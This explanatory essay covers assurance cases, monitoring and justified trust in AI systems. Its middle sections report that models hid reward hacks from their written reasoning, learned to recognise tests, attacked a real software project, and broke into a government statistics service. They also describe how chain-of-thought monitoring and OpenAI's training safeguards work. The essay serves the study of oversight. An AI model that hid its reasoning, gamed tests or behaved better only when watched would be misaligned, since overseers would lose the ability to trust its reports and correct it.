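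Developers have to produce both the system and the case for it. Assessors review the case without redoing the work, though they may also commission their own analyses. A hospital buying a scan reader is in the position of an assessor. It can't rebuild the vendor's argument, but it can ask which defeaters the vendor considered and run the check on 300 local tumours itself. If the vendor retrains the reader, the hospital has to ask whether the case still describes it, and the claim about the tested version is the first to fail.

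### Putting a number on the confidence

A hospital might want to know how confident the whole case entitles it to be. Bloomfield and Rushby build up a figure for the top claim from the figures for the claims below it. They used to do this in two ways. The simpler was to multiply. If the hospital is 95% confident in each of its four supporting claims, and they are independent, its confidence in the top claim is

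0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The more cautious way was to add up the doubts. Four doubts of 5% make 20%, which leaves 80% confidence. This works even if the claims are not independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give very low figures for any large case and take little account of the argument's structure. With 40 supporting claims at 95% each, multiplication gives 13% and the sum of doubts gives zero. Multiplication can also lower the figure when evidence is added. Suppose a vendor has tested its program for crashes and is 90% confident that there are none. A second team then analyses the code by a different method, which alone would also justify 90% confidence. Multiplying the two gives 81%, which is lower than the figure from testing alone.

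Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon object that numerical confidence figures give a false sense of precision. This matters because an official who sees "97% confident" at the top of a safety case may not read the rest. They also devised counterexamples to several published methods for calculating confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that relying on numbers can do harm. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, engineers were seriously worried about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on calculated risks that were much too low. Words can also mislead, as when people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure.

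Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway with two points. First, they say other methods rely partly or mostly on the numbers to decide whether an argument is good. In Assurance 2.0, assessors have to check the logic and answer the defeaters before they calculate anything, so a high figure cannot make up for a bad argument. Second, they point to a new method of calculation, published in December 2025, in which the result depends on why a claim has several lower claims supporting it. If the lower claims address the same worry in different ways, confidence can rise. For the vendor that checked twice, the remaining doubt is 1% if the two checks have independent blind spots and 10% if they have the same ones. They maintain that the counterexamples do not affect this method.

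Avoiding the known counterexamples is an improvement, but it does not show that the figures are accurate. Somebody still has to choose a probability for a claim such as "the trial's patients resemble ours", and nobody can measure that probability. Experts can also disagree sharply, as the 12 who judged a safety function did. Even a small error matters if the top claim is about very rare failures.

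The figures are more useful for comparing options. Suppose the hospital is 99% confident in each of three claims and 80% confident that its patients resemble the trial's. The argument needs all four claims, so the hospital can multiply these figures, which gives an overall confidence of 78%. Removing all doubt about the first three claims would raise the overall confidence only to 80%. A check on local scans that raised confidence in the resemblance to 95% would raise the overall confidence to 92%. The hospital should pay for the local check, and it would reach the same decision if the 80% were 70% or 85%. Aviation and the car industry similarly require less evidence for components that pose less risk, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the figures to decide how much less.

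### The battery monitor

An assurance case can succeed for one property and fail for others. The engineers could show Innocuity for a neural network that monitored an aircraft battery, but they could not fully show Intent or Correctness.

Intent and Correctness both depended on the claim that the data represented real operating conditions, so the lack of support for that claim weakened two of the three branches of the engineers' argument. Innocuity depended on the possible consequences of an unexpected estimate, which the engineers could examine without knowing why the network produced that estimate.

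The crew of such an aircraft would be justified in believing that the monitor does nothing harmful beyond its task, but not in relying on its estimates to decide whether the battery will last the flight. An airline could reasonably install it next to an existing gauge and compare the two for a year. This would do little to improve safety at first, but it would provide the missing evidence about real operating conditions.

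Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about traditional systems, such as flight controls and nuclear protection systems, and discussed AI elsewhere. They argue that justified confidence requires a "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its engineers have dealt with them. Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network. The battery monitor example suggests a partial substitute: limit what the network's output can affect, and base the case for confidence on those limits.

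### A model's written reasoning as evidence

An AI agent that can run commands can affect far more than a battery gauge can, so developers also want evidence of what it is trying to do. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers typically have one AI model read another's reasoning and actions so that they can stop the second model before it does harm. Reasoning that contains no sign of a forbidden plan is some evidence that the model doesn't have one.

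The strength of this evidence depends on how often a model would carry out such a plan without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this frequency changed. The developers penalized reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A coding model might, for example, alter the tests its program has to pass. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

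Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any product, so they do not describe the Gemini models that people use.

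An assessor who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model was getting worse. Good's measure shows how much weaker the evidence became. If the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions a hack, then at the start of training an honest solution was about nine times as likely as a hacked one to come with reasoning that didn't mention hacking (1 divided by 0.112). By the end, it was less than three times as likely (1 divided by 0.364). If a tenth of all solutions are hacks, a solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking has a 1.2% chance of being a hack at the start of training. By the end, the chance is 3.9%, or 5.0% if hacks have also become 26% more common.

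The assessor's trust could still be justified if she had no way of knowing about the mistake. Once she learns of it, she has a defeater that weakens her reason for thinking that a solution is honest, without showing that any given solution is a hack. A developer who wants to use written reasoning in an assurance case should therefore add the claim that training put no pressure on what the model writes, and support it with the training records. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why.

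Avoiding that mistake may not be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. The first, solving hard problems without writing any reasoning, improves as models get better at predicting text and with some changes to their design. The second, controlling what appears in the reasoning, can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect indicators, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI similarly reports, from its pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

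A developer can also learn of such a weakness too late. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its reasoning than any later model up to October 2026. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for this ability did not exist yet. A safety case written at the time could have answered every objection raised so far and still relied too much on the model's reasoning. Indefeasible confidence requires people to judge that no important objection remains, and in a field this new they have little basis for that judgement.

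### Models that recognise tests

Testers can ignore the reasoning and look only at what a model does. But evidence from behavior is also weaker if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it might behave better in tests than in real use.

Two findings from 2026 suggest that models now recognise tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. The other finding comes from AISI's follow-up to a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI replayed the scenario with other models and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

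The newer models may be better behaved, or they may only be better at noticing tests. The lower attack rate fits both explanations, so by itself it is weak evidence that the models are better behaved. AISI could compare the runs in which a model mentioned a test with those in which it did not. An equally low attack rate in both would support the view that the models had improved. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and the ability to control its written reasoning would make this easier, because testers rely on that reasoning to find out whether a model has recognised a test.

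If an agent recognises some tasks as tests, a developer can also overestimate how much evidence those tests provide. When an agent completes 3,000 independent and realistic tasks without a harmful action, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it acts harmfully on fewer than about one task in 1,000. But suppose the agent recognised 80% of the tasks as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then only the other 600 tasks are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they support a limit of about one in 200. If it recognised every task, the 3,000 successes would provide no such evidence. The agent may still be safe, but the developer would need other reasons to believe that.

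A model's recognition that it is being tested matters less for claims about its abilities than for claims about its intentions. A model that knows it is in a test can hide a bad intention, but good performance on a difficult task is still reliable evidence that it can do the task. If testers push a model hard to break into a computer and it fails, recognition is a problem only if the model might be failing on purpose.

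### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is an assurance case whose top claim is about safety. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It has therefore committed to writing the documentation and working towards the standard of a safety case, but not to meeting that standard before each run.

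In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜 summarises OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, confines it to a sealed-off computing environment, and monitors it while it runs. OpenAI also has to track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

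Several of the rules resemble the search for defeaters. A member of another team writes a "dissent report" after looking for holes in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing all affected runs. After a serious incident, OpenAI must publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. OpenAI took almost a month to tell the Australian agency about the intrusion into the Medicare statistics service.

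One likely defeater is that monitoring models through their written reasoning will get harder, as OpenAI predicted in November. In the same article, it described the ability to monitor its models as a "core pillar" of its safety cases. The company can also monitor a model's actions and internal activity, but it says it has relied on the reasoning so far. A safety case that was adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next, even if the wording, the rules and the monitoring software stay the same. OpenAI would need to measure how much each new model's reasoning reveals.

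Confinement is easier to defend, for the same reason that the battery monitor's Innocuity was. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access. If that barrier holds, a model in training can't break into a government website, whatever it intends or writes. Engineers still have to show that the barrier holds, and a capable model may find flaws they missed, but they can inspect a network connection much more easily than the model's intentions.

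A developer has to loosen a model's confinement when people start using it. OpenAI relies mainly on confinement during research, adds behavioural tests and close monitoring when its own staff use the model, and after release tries to protect against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. Confinement therefore provides the strongest evidence of safety during training, and much weaker evidence for a released agent that customers connect to their email and files. The safety case for that agent depends more on behavioural tests and monitoring, which are becoming less reliable as evidence.

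How well the rules work also depends on how people apply them. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left because of the company's culture, not a missing rule. Robinson thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, the author of a dissent report may have too little time to find the serious defeaters, and the leaders with a veto may be reluctant to use it.

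Outside assessors could provide evidence on this. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work on its premises and independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can look for defeaters without having a stake in a launch, but OpenAI's leaders hold the veto over a training run.

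## When a person's trust in a system is justified

Few people who rely on a system read an assurance case for it. A radiologist may have seen a summary of the scan reader's trial, and her patients have probably seen nothing. They all still have to decide how far to trust the scan reader, and some of their decisions will be more reasonable than others.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, distinguish two senses of "justified trust". In the first, a person's evidence gives her good reason to believe the system is trustworthy. In the second, the system really is trustworthy, which makes the trust well-grounded. They think the second sense is the one that ultimately matters, but the paper is mostly about the first because people can only act on the evidence they have.

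Evidence may also make trust permissible, or be so strong that withholding trust would be a mistake. Suppose two radiologists have read the same sound trial, and one starts using the scan reader while the other waits for a second trial. If the evidence only permits trust, both are reasonable. Manzini and colleagues use the weaker standard, which requires only that trust be permissible.

### Competence and alignment

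Unlike a system that only reads scans, an AI assistant may plan a user's trips, manage her money and advise her about her health. Manzini and colleagues argue that trust in such an assistant requires evidence of both competence and alignment. An assistant is competent if it can do what it is supposed to do, and aligned if it acts in line with the user's values and interests. The user also has to judge the competence and alignment of the developer, which may have the skill to build a good assistant but earn more from one that favours its advertisers.

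One of their examples is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a trusted friend, but its developer designed it to favor airlines and hotels that have paid for this treatment. It might book her a room for $200 when an equally good one next door costs $170. She would have a pleasant stay in either room. Ten pleasant stays are therefore good evidence that the assistant can book hotels, but almost no evidence about whose interests it serves, because she would expect them whether or not it favored paying hotels. To find out whose interests it serves, she would have to compare prices herself or learn how the developer makes its money.

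The two properties are sometimes hard to separate. Manzini and colleagues also describe a medical assistant whose developers trained it on a forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses, so its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe. They count this as accidental misalignment, though it could as easily be called a lack of competence. The distinction is most useful in cases like the hotel, where a good record on one property is no evidence of the other.

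Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels that trust in an AI assistant is justified. The first is the assistant's design, including tests of how people actually use it. The second is the developer's practices, such as having a team that tests the assistant independently of the people who built it. The third is outside governance by regulators, auditors and standards bodies. This is necessary because a developer has commercial motives and may have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Manzini and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

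Demanding that much evidence is reasonable for an assistant that can spend the user's savings, but it is a lot for one that suggests a recipe. Manzini and colleagues called their account speculative because highly capable assistants did not exist in 2024. The agent that later broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service is a real example of competence without alignment, because it had the skill to get in but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government wanted it to.

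### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust in an AI is always trust that it will keep some contract, so anyone discussing such trust should state the contract. They add that trust requires the user to see a risk. A radiologist who has already found a tumour is not trusting the AI scan reader when it flags the same one, since she would lose nothing if it were wrong.

A contract can be narrower than overall accuracy. Suppose a program classifies tumours as benign or malignant and is right half the time, no better than chance. An analysis then shows that it is nearly always right about lung tumours and usually wrong about the rest. Its accuracy has not changed, but a doctor can now trust it with lung tumours. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its average performance than on whether the user can tell when it is right.

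A radiologist who trusts a good scan reader because its interface looks polished has well-grounded but unwarranted trust, since she would trust a worse reader just as much. Jacovi and colleagues propose detecting such cases by measuring people's trust, changing the quality of the model, and measuring their trust again. Suppose two radiologists both rate their trust in the reader at nine out of ten. In a test on old scans, engineers replace it with a version that catches half as many tumours. The first radiologist, who admires the display, still gives it a nine. The second, who compares its flags with the biopsy results, now gives it a three, which shows that only the second radiologist's trust depended on how well the reader worked.

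The experiment does not show whether the level of trust is right. Ferrario and Loi point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any particular amount of trust. If a third radiologist's rating fell from nine to eight and a half, the drop in quality would have affected her trust, but she would still trust the reader far too much.

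Whether a change to the reader affects a person's trust also depends on when the change happens. Suppose a radiologist trusts the reader because of a sound trial. If engineers had made it worse before the trial, the trial would have exposed the problem and she would not have trusted it. If they make it worse afterwards, she may not notice for months. Jacovi and colleagues require only that changing the model could in theory change her trust, and the change before the trial seems to meet that requirement. But a hospital that wants its staff's trust to track the reader's performance after the purchase has to keep checking it.

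### Conflicting definitions

Other researchers use these words differently. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers from 2012 to 2022 in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. One definition they collected calls trust "warranted" if the user's view of a system's capabilities matches its actual capabilities, which is the same as calibrated trust. Ferrario and Loi note that in philosophy, "warrant" often means whatever turns a true belief into knowledge.

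"Appropriate" trust has no agreed definition either. Some papers use it for trust that matches the system's performance, and one uses it for a justified belief that the trusted party has suitable dispositions. Another defines it as the share of tasks on which people followed the model when it was right or ignored it when it was wrong.

Definitions of justified trust conflict mainly over what trust should be compared with. Manzini and colleagues compare it with the trustor's evidence, while Mehrotra and colleagues call trust justified when a person's behaviour is appropriate given how trustworthy the system is. If an honest but unrepresentative trial misleads a radiologist into trusting a poor scan-reading system, her trust is justified on the first definition but not on the second. If a colleague buys a good system on a whim, his trust is justified only on the second. A study that finds little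 "justified trust" may therefore mean that users were careless and need better judgement, or that they were careful but had misleading evidence and need better trials.

### Justification from a reliable process

Some philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, regardless of the believer's evidence. Goldman's version of this view is called process reliabilism. On this view, a child who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018) and called the result computational reliabilism.

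*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. It must tend to be right across the cases it could be given, not just those it has already been given.

The theory is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to survey all the parameters of a neural network, which nobody can do. People look instead for indicators of reliability, which Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, sort into three types: technical performance, such as low error rates in validation tests; how well the system draws on established science; and scrutiny by other researchers and the wider public. For example, after the AI system BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19,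 other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in some patients. The team that had used the system agreed and advised caution for those patients. The debate gave people better reasons to accept the suggestion, within limits, without anyone having to examine the algorithm's inner workings.

Durán and Pozzi concede that people rarely have all the relevant indicators, so they can give too much weight to the few they have. A hospital that knows only a scan reader's accuracy may give that figure more weight than it would if it also knew where the training scans came from.

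A more basic difficulty is that "most of the time" can refer to different sets of cases. Suppose an algorithm reads scans from 10,000 patients, finds 95 of the 100 tumours and raises 300 false alarms. It is right about 97% of the patients, so it seems reliable. But only about a quarter of its flags are correct, so a radiologist who believed them all would usually be wrong. The theory has to treat the algorithm when it flags a scan as a separate process from the algorithm when it clears one. Philosophers call the question of how narrowly to describe a process the generality problem, and Durán's definition does not settle it.

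Durán's own test case is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Durán gives its accuracy as about 95%, but this figure measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals, not how many faces it classifies correctly. Durán denies that such accuracy would justify believing that anyone is a criminal. That is surely correct, but it does not follow from the definition alone, which would count the network as reliable if it were right most of the time. The objection has to come from the indicators. No accepted science connects the curve of a person's mouth with crime, and Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set of faces.

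### The wolf and the husky

In *Prior to Trust* (2024), Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero imagine a program that identifies wolves in photographs and has done well in tests. Two people give it a picture of a wolf and a picture of a Siberian husky, and it labels both "wolf". One person, who knows little about dogs, accepts both labels, while the other, a dog trainer, recognises the husky and rejects the second label.

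The same reliable program produced both labels. If reliability were enough to justify belief, the trainer would be as justified as the other user in believing that the husky is a wolf, which is absurd. A reliabilist can reply that reliability provides only defeasible reasons, meaning reasons that other evidence can outweigh. The trainer has such evidence and the other user does not. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states reliabilism in this defeasible form.

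Suppose the program applies the label "wolf" to 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies. The lay user cannot tell the animals apart and starts with even odds, so after seeing the label she should be 95% confident that the husky is a wolf. The trainer looks at the picture and puts the chance that it shows a wolf at 1%, which the label should raise only to 16%. Both have drawn the right conclusion from the evidence they have, so the lay user's belief is justified even though it is false.

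Petrolo and colleagues describe two kinds of trust in the program, one based only on its test results and one based also on what the person already believes. It may be simpler to say that the trainer trusts the program but not this output. She expected some mistakes, so a single one gives her little reason to trust the program less. Durán and Pozzi ask whether physicians may keep relying on a medical AI that has missed one patient's cancer. If the AI's specification allows 50 misses per 1,000 tumours, one miss is unsurprising, though the physicians should still find out whether it was a new or dangerous kind of miss.

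If the program labelled ten huskies in a row "wolf", the trainer should stop trusting it with huskies. It might have learned to treat snow as a sign of a wolf, and its good overall record might come from tests that included few huskies. The lay user would not notice the pattern. Like the trainer, an experienced radiologist can catch some of the mistakes made by a program that reads scans. A clinic that buys such a program because it has no radiologist is in the lay user's position, so it depends much more on how well someone else has tested the program.

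### Whether the user needs access to the grounds

Suppose two scan readers are equally reliable but only one has been tested in a trial. Durán's definition implies that a radiologist is justified in believing the outputs of either, even if she knows nothing about the untested one. This is an externalist view, on which a belief can be justified by facts the believer does not know. Internalists reply that she has no reason to believe the untested reader.

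Ferrario and Loi think that the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. They read Durán and Formanek as telling people to look for indicators of reliability, not to rely on a system that nobody has tested. An internalist can agree that evidence of a system's reliability is a good reason to believe its outputs. The remaining question is who has to have that evidence. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that stakeholders, including the public, cannot just assume that a system's results are correct, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences. Patients could not meet this demand if each had to study the trial herself, but a patient might meet it by relying on someone who has.

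Ferrario argues in *Through the Sands of Time* (2023) that computational reliabilism has a different flaw. The theory bases the trustworthiness of outputs on the system's reliability, but describes reliability as a tendency to produce trustworthy outputs, which is circular without an independent definition of trustworthiness. Ferrario therefore applies the test of reliability to the user's method of assessing the system. A person's degree of confidence in a system is justified if and only if it comes from an assessment method that usually produces confidence matching the system's actual trustworthiness.

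Suppose one hospital buyer tests every product on 300 local scans, and her confidence is about right for 18 products out of 20. Another buyer judges products by their brochures, and his confidence is about right for seven. If both are confident in the same good product, only the first buyer's confidence is justified. Her confidence in the two products she misjudged was also justified, which is the right verdict because an honest test misled her. Ferrario's account is still externalist, because the buyer may not know how good her method is. But a hospital could find out by recording its buyers' predictions and comparing them with how the products later performed.

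### Right answers by luck

A person can have good reasons for a belief and be right only by luck. Someone who looks at a stopped clock reading 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 has a justified, true belief about the time. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time, because the clock would have read 8:14 whatever the time was. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that AI can also succeed by luck in a similar way, and that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

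The main example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A hospital trains it on healthy patients' X-rays from one source and infected patients' X-rays from another. The two sets show different amounts of space above the patient's shoulders, and the model partly learns to rely on that difference. It does extremely well in the hospital's tests and may do reasonably well in practice. But a technician could easily have changed its answer by positioning the patient differently. It therefore fails what philosophers call the safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been wrong.

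Vandenburgh also compares such models with statistical evidence in court. If one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, that figure alone is not enough to hold it liable for a crash involving an unidentified bus. Similarly, a model that hardly ever detects a rare disease is nearly always right, but its outputs provide almost no information about any particular patient.

Requiring knowledge seems too strict for much of medicine. If a scan reader is right about only one flag in four, a radiologist cannot know from a flag that there is a tumour. She should still order another test, because a one-in-four chance of cancer easily justifies one. A court needs better grounds to punish a company. Vandenburgh's argument is stronger as a warning about the future. A model that succeeds because of an accident in its training data will probably fail when the accident no longer holds, so finding out what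 a model relies on can be good evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

Luck can affect the evaluation as well as the model. Suppose a hospital evaluates scan readers with faulty software that reports that every reader catches 97% of tumours, and the first reader it evaluates really does. The radiologist's trust is justified and well-grounded but not warranted, because a bad reader would have received the same score. Ferrario and Loi think such cases are of little practical interest, but this one would matter to a hospital that planned to use the same software to evaluate its next purchase.

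### What explanations add

Ferrario and Loi ask whether explanations of an AI's outputs can increase trust that is both justified and warranted. They define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, so a doctor who double-checks every output relies on the AI but hardly trusts it. On this account, explanations foster a doctor's trust only if they give her good reason to believe the AI is trustworthy, and so lead her to check it less.

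Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do this. Tests can show how often a program is right without explaining how it works. A doctor who studies an explanation to see whether an output is wrong is monitoring the program more closely. They add that people would not be justified in considering an explainable program tested on a few cases more reliable than an unexplained one that has succeeded on many more cases of many kinds.

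They see a better role for explanations when the trustor is a patient, who has to trust the doctor and the program together. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI disagree about a skin lesion. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with her level of experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. She then looks at a map of the parts of the image that most influenced its answer and finds they are far from the lesion. This gives her a good reason to follow her own judgement. Patients can therefore have more reason to trust medical AI if their doctors do not trust it completely.

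Whether an AI's explanations improve the decisions a doctor makes with it depends on how she uses them. Suppose the AI alone is right in 900 cases out of 1,000. If its explanations lead the doctor to correct 40 of its mistakes and wrongly overrule 10 of its correct answers, the pair is right in 930 cases. If she wrongly overrules 60 instead, the pair is right in 880, fewer than the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes to treat complementarity, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, as one indicator that their joint outputs are reliable. The Swedish breast-screening trial provides part of the evidence for complementarity, but it did not test the AI alone.

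Ferrario and Loi may underestimate how much an explanation can tell a user about the program. The hospital with the COVID-19 model had excellent test results, but a map that highlighted the space above patients' shoulders would have given it reason to doubt that those results would carry over to new patients. Tests on X-rays from other hospitals could have exposed the same problem, but a hospital may not have any. An explanation that reveals an absurd method is strong evidence against a program. The evidence in its favour is weaker when an explanation looks sensible, since the program may still make many mistakes.

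An explanation can also answer a different question from the one the user needs answered. Durán and Pozzi describe a program that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income. He had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. A report on the program attributed the result mainly to his marital status and education, not to his ethnicity or country of origin. This would matter to someone worried about discrimination, but it does not show that his income was low.

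Explanations can also be wrong. They often come from a second program, which may be biased or misrepresent the first. Durán and Pozzi point out that checking the second program with a third raises the same doubt about the third. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses AI systems that take the correct action but explain it incorrectly, and classes their success as a form of luck. A user who accepts an assistant's answer because its explanation sounds sensible therefore has a weak reason to accept it, unless she can check the explanation or has evidence that such explanations are usually accurate.

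### Second-hand grounds

Most users cannot judge a system's reasoning even when it is simple. Jacovi and colleagues note that a layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for a task that needs expertise without knowing whether the steps are right. She has to rely on evidence of how the system behaves, much of which will come from other people. Her trust can still be warranted, but only if the system is trustworthy and the evidence is good enough to show it.

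A certificate is useful evidence if the certifier would probably have refused to certify a bad product. Suppose 80 of the 100 scan readers on the market are good. A strict certifier passes 76 of the good ones and 2 of the 20 bad ones, so someone who knows only that a reader has the certificate can be 97% confident that it is good. A lenient certifier passes the same 76 good readers and 18 of the bad ones, so its certificate raises that confidence only from 80% to 81%. The two certificates may look the same to a patient, so she also needs some reason to think that the certifier is strict, such as a record of refusing products or an income that does not depend on the vendors.

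The certificate also has to cover what the person trusts the system to do. Proof that a scan reader stores data securely is no evidence that it finds tumours, and a trial of last year's version may not apply to this year's. Endorsements that share a source can add little to one another. If 20 hospitals use a scan reader because of the same trial, learning this gives a patient little more evidence than the trial itself.

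A track record comes from real use, but users often see only part of it. A radiologist learns of a false alarm as soon as the follow-up test comes back, but she may not learn of a missed tumour until the patient falls ill a year later. A scan-reading system that misses 20% of tumours can therefore look almost as good in its first six months as one that misses 5%. Similarly, fifty good answers about cooking from an AI assistant are some evidence about the next recipe but hardly any about a tax return, and people tend to need help most with questions whose answers they cannot check.

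Second-hand evidence about assistants is less developed than for older technologies. Manzini and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI lacked the established standards of other industries, and that much of the documentation was meant for regulators and experts. Someone has to explain this documentation to users before it can justify their trust. A product may combine one company's model with another's application, which makes it harder to know which company's record matters. OpenAI's decision to let outside researchers evaluate its models on its premises could help, if they can publish their findings.

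Even good second-hand grounds for trust sometimes fail. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients presumably assumed that somebody had checked her degree, which is usually a safe assumption. Their trust was justified but not well-grounded, and they could hardly have done more to protect themselves, although her employers could have. Similarly, a patient who trusts a scan reader because her hospital chose it is reasonable to do so if hospitals usually test what they buy, but the hospital cannot use her trust to justify its own.

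## How well people's trust follows a system's performance

A radiologist can have good reasons to trust a scan reader and still trust it more than its performance warrants. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people's trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's trustworthiness. The idea comes from research on automation, and *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) cites work on it going back to 1987. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two errors their usual names, misuse for relying on automation too much and disuse for neglecting automation that would help.

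Suppose an automated scan reader finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a radiologist working alone finds 90. If she stops looking at unflagged scans, which is misuse, nobody will find the other five, including any that she would have spotted. If she ignores the reader's flags, which is disuse, she will miss ten. She does best if she takes the flags seriously and still looks for what the reader tends to miss.

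Trust can also be right on average but of little help with a particular scan. If a quarter of the reader's flags are correct and the radiologist gives every flag a 25% chance, her trust is calibrated, but she can't tell which flags to follow up first. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, how well people tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones.

### How people form a view of a system

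Schlicker and colleagues explain the match or mismatch with a model borrowed from research on how people judge one another. People cannot directly observe that a stranger is extraverted, so they infer it from signs such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. They have to infer a system's trustworthiness from signs too.

The model begins with actual trustworthiness, the degree to which a system meets the trustor's own standards for a task at a given time. A system with 85% accuracy may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert may require 95%. Cues are evidence that may show how trustworthy the system is, such as its error rate, its display, a certificate or a colleague's opinion. The trustor detects some of these cues, interprets them and weighs them against one another. The result is perceived trustworthiness, her usually incomplete view of how well the system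 meets her standards.

Her view will be accurate only if the cues are relevant and available and she detects them and uses them correctly. A friendly synthetic voice and a polished display are irrelevant cues. Relevant cues can also become irrelevant, as trial results do when the vendor retrains the reader, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving performance figures an expiry date.

Relevant evidence may be unavailable, for instance because the vendor keeps its training data secret, or it may be available but go unnoticed. The manual might warn that the reader does badly on scans from older machines, but the radiologist may miss the warning because the only link to that page is faint, or skip it because she has a backlog of patients.

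A radiologist can also notice a relevant cue and give it the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that people are swayed more by a few experiences of their own than by large tests, and more by early errors than by later ones. Suppose a sound trial on 1,000 tumours found that the reader misses 5%, but it misses two of the first ten that the radiologist checks. About one radiologist in 12 would see at least two misses in the first ten by chance. If she lets her ten tumours outweigh the trial's 1,000, she will stop trusting a good reader.

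In the model, she trusts the reader if its perceived trustworthiness passes her personal threshold, which is lower for people who trust easily. Whether she acts on that trust depends on the stakes. She might trust the reader and still check every scan, because a missed cancer is so serious. If a study records only whether people follow a system's advice, researchers can therefore mistake caution for distrust.

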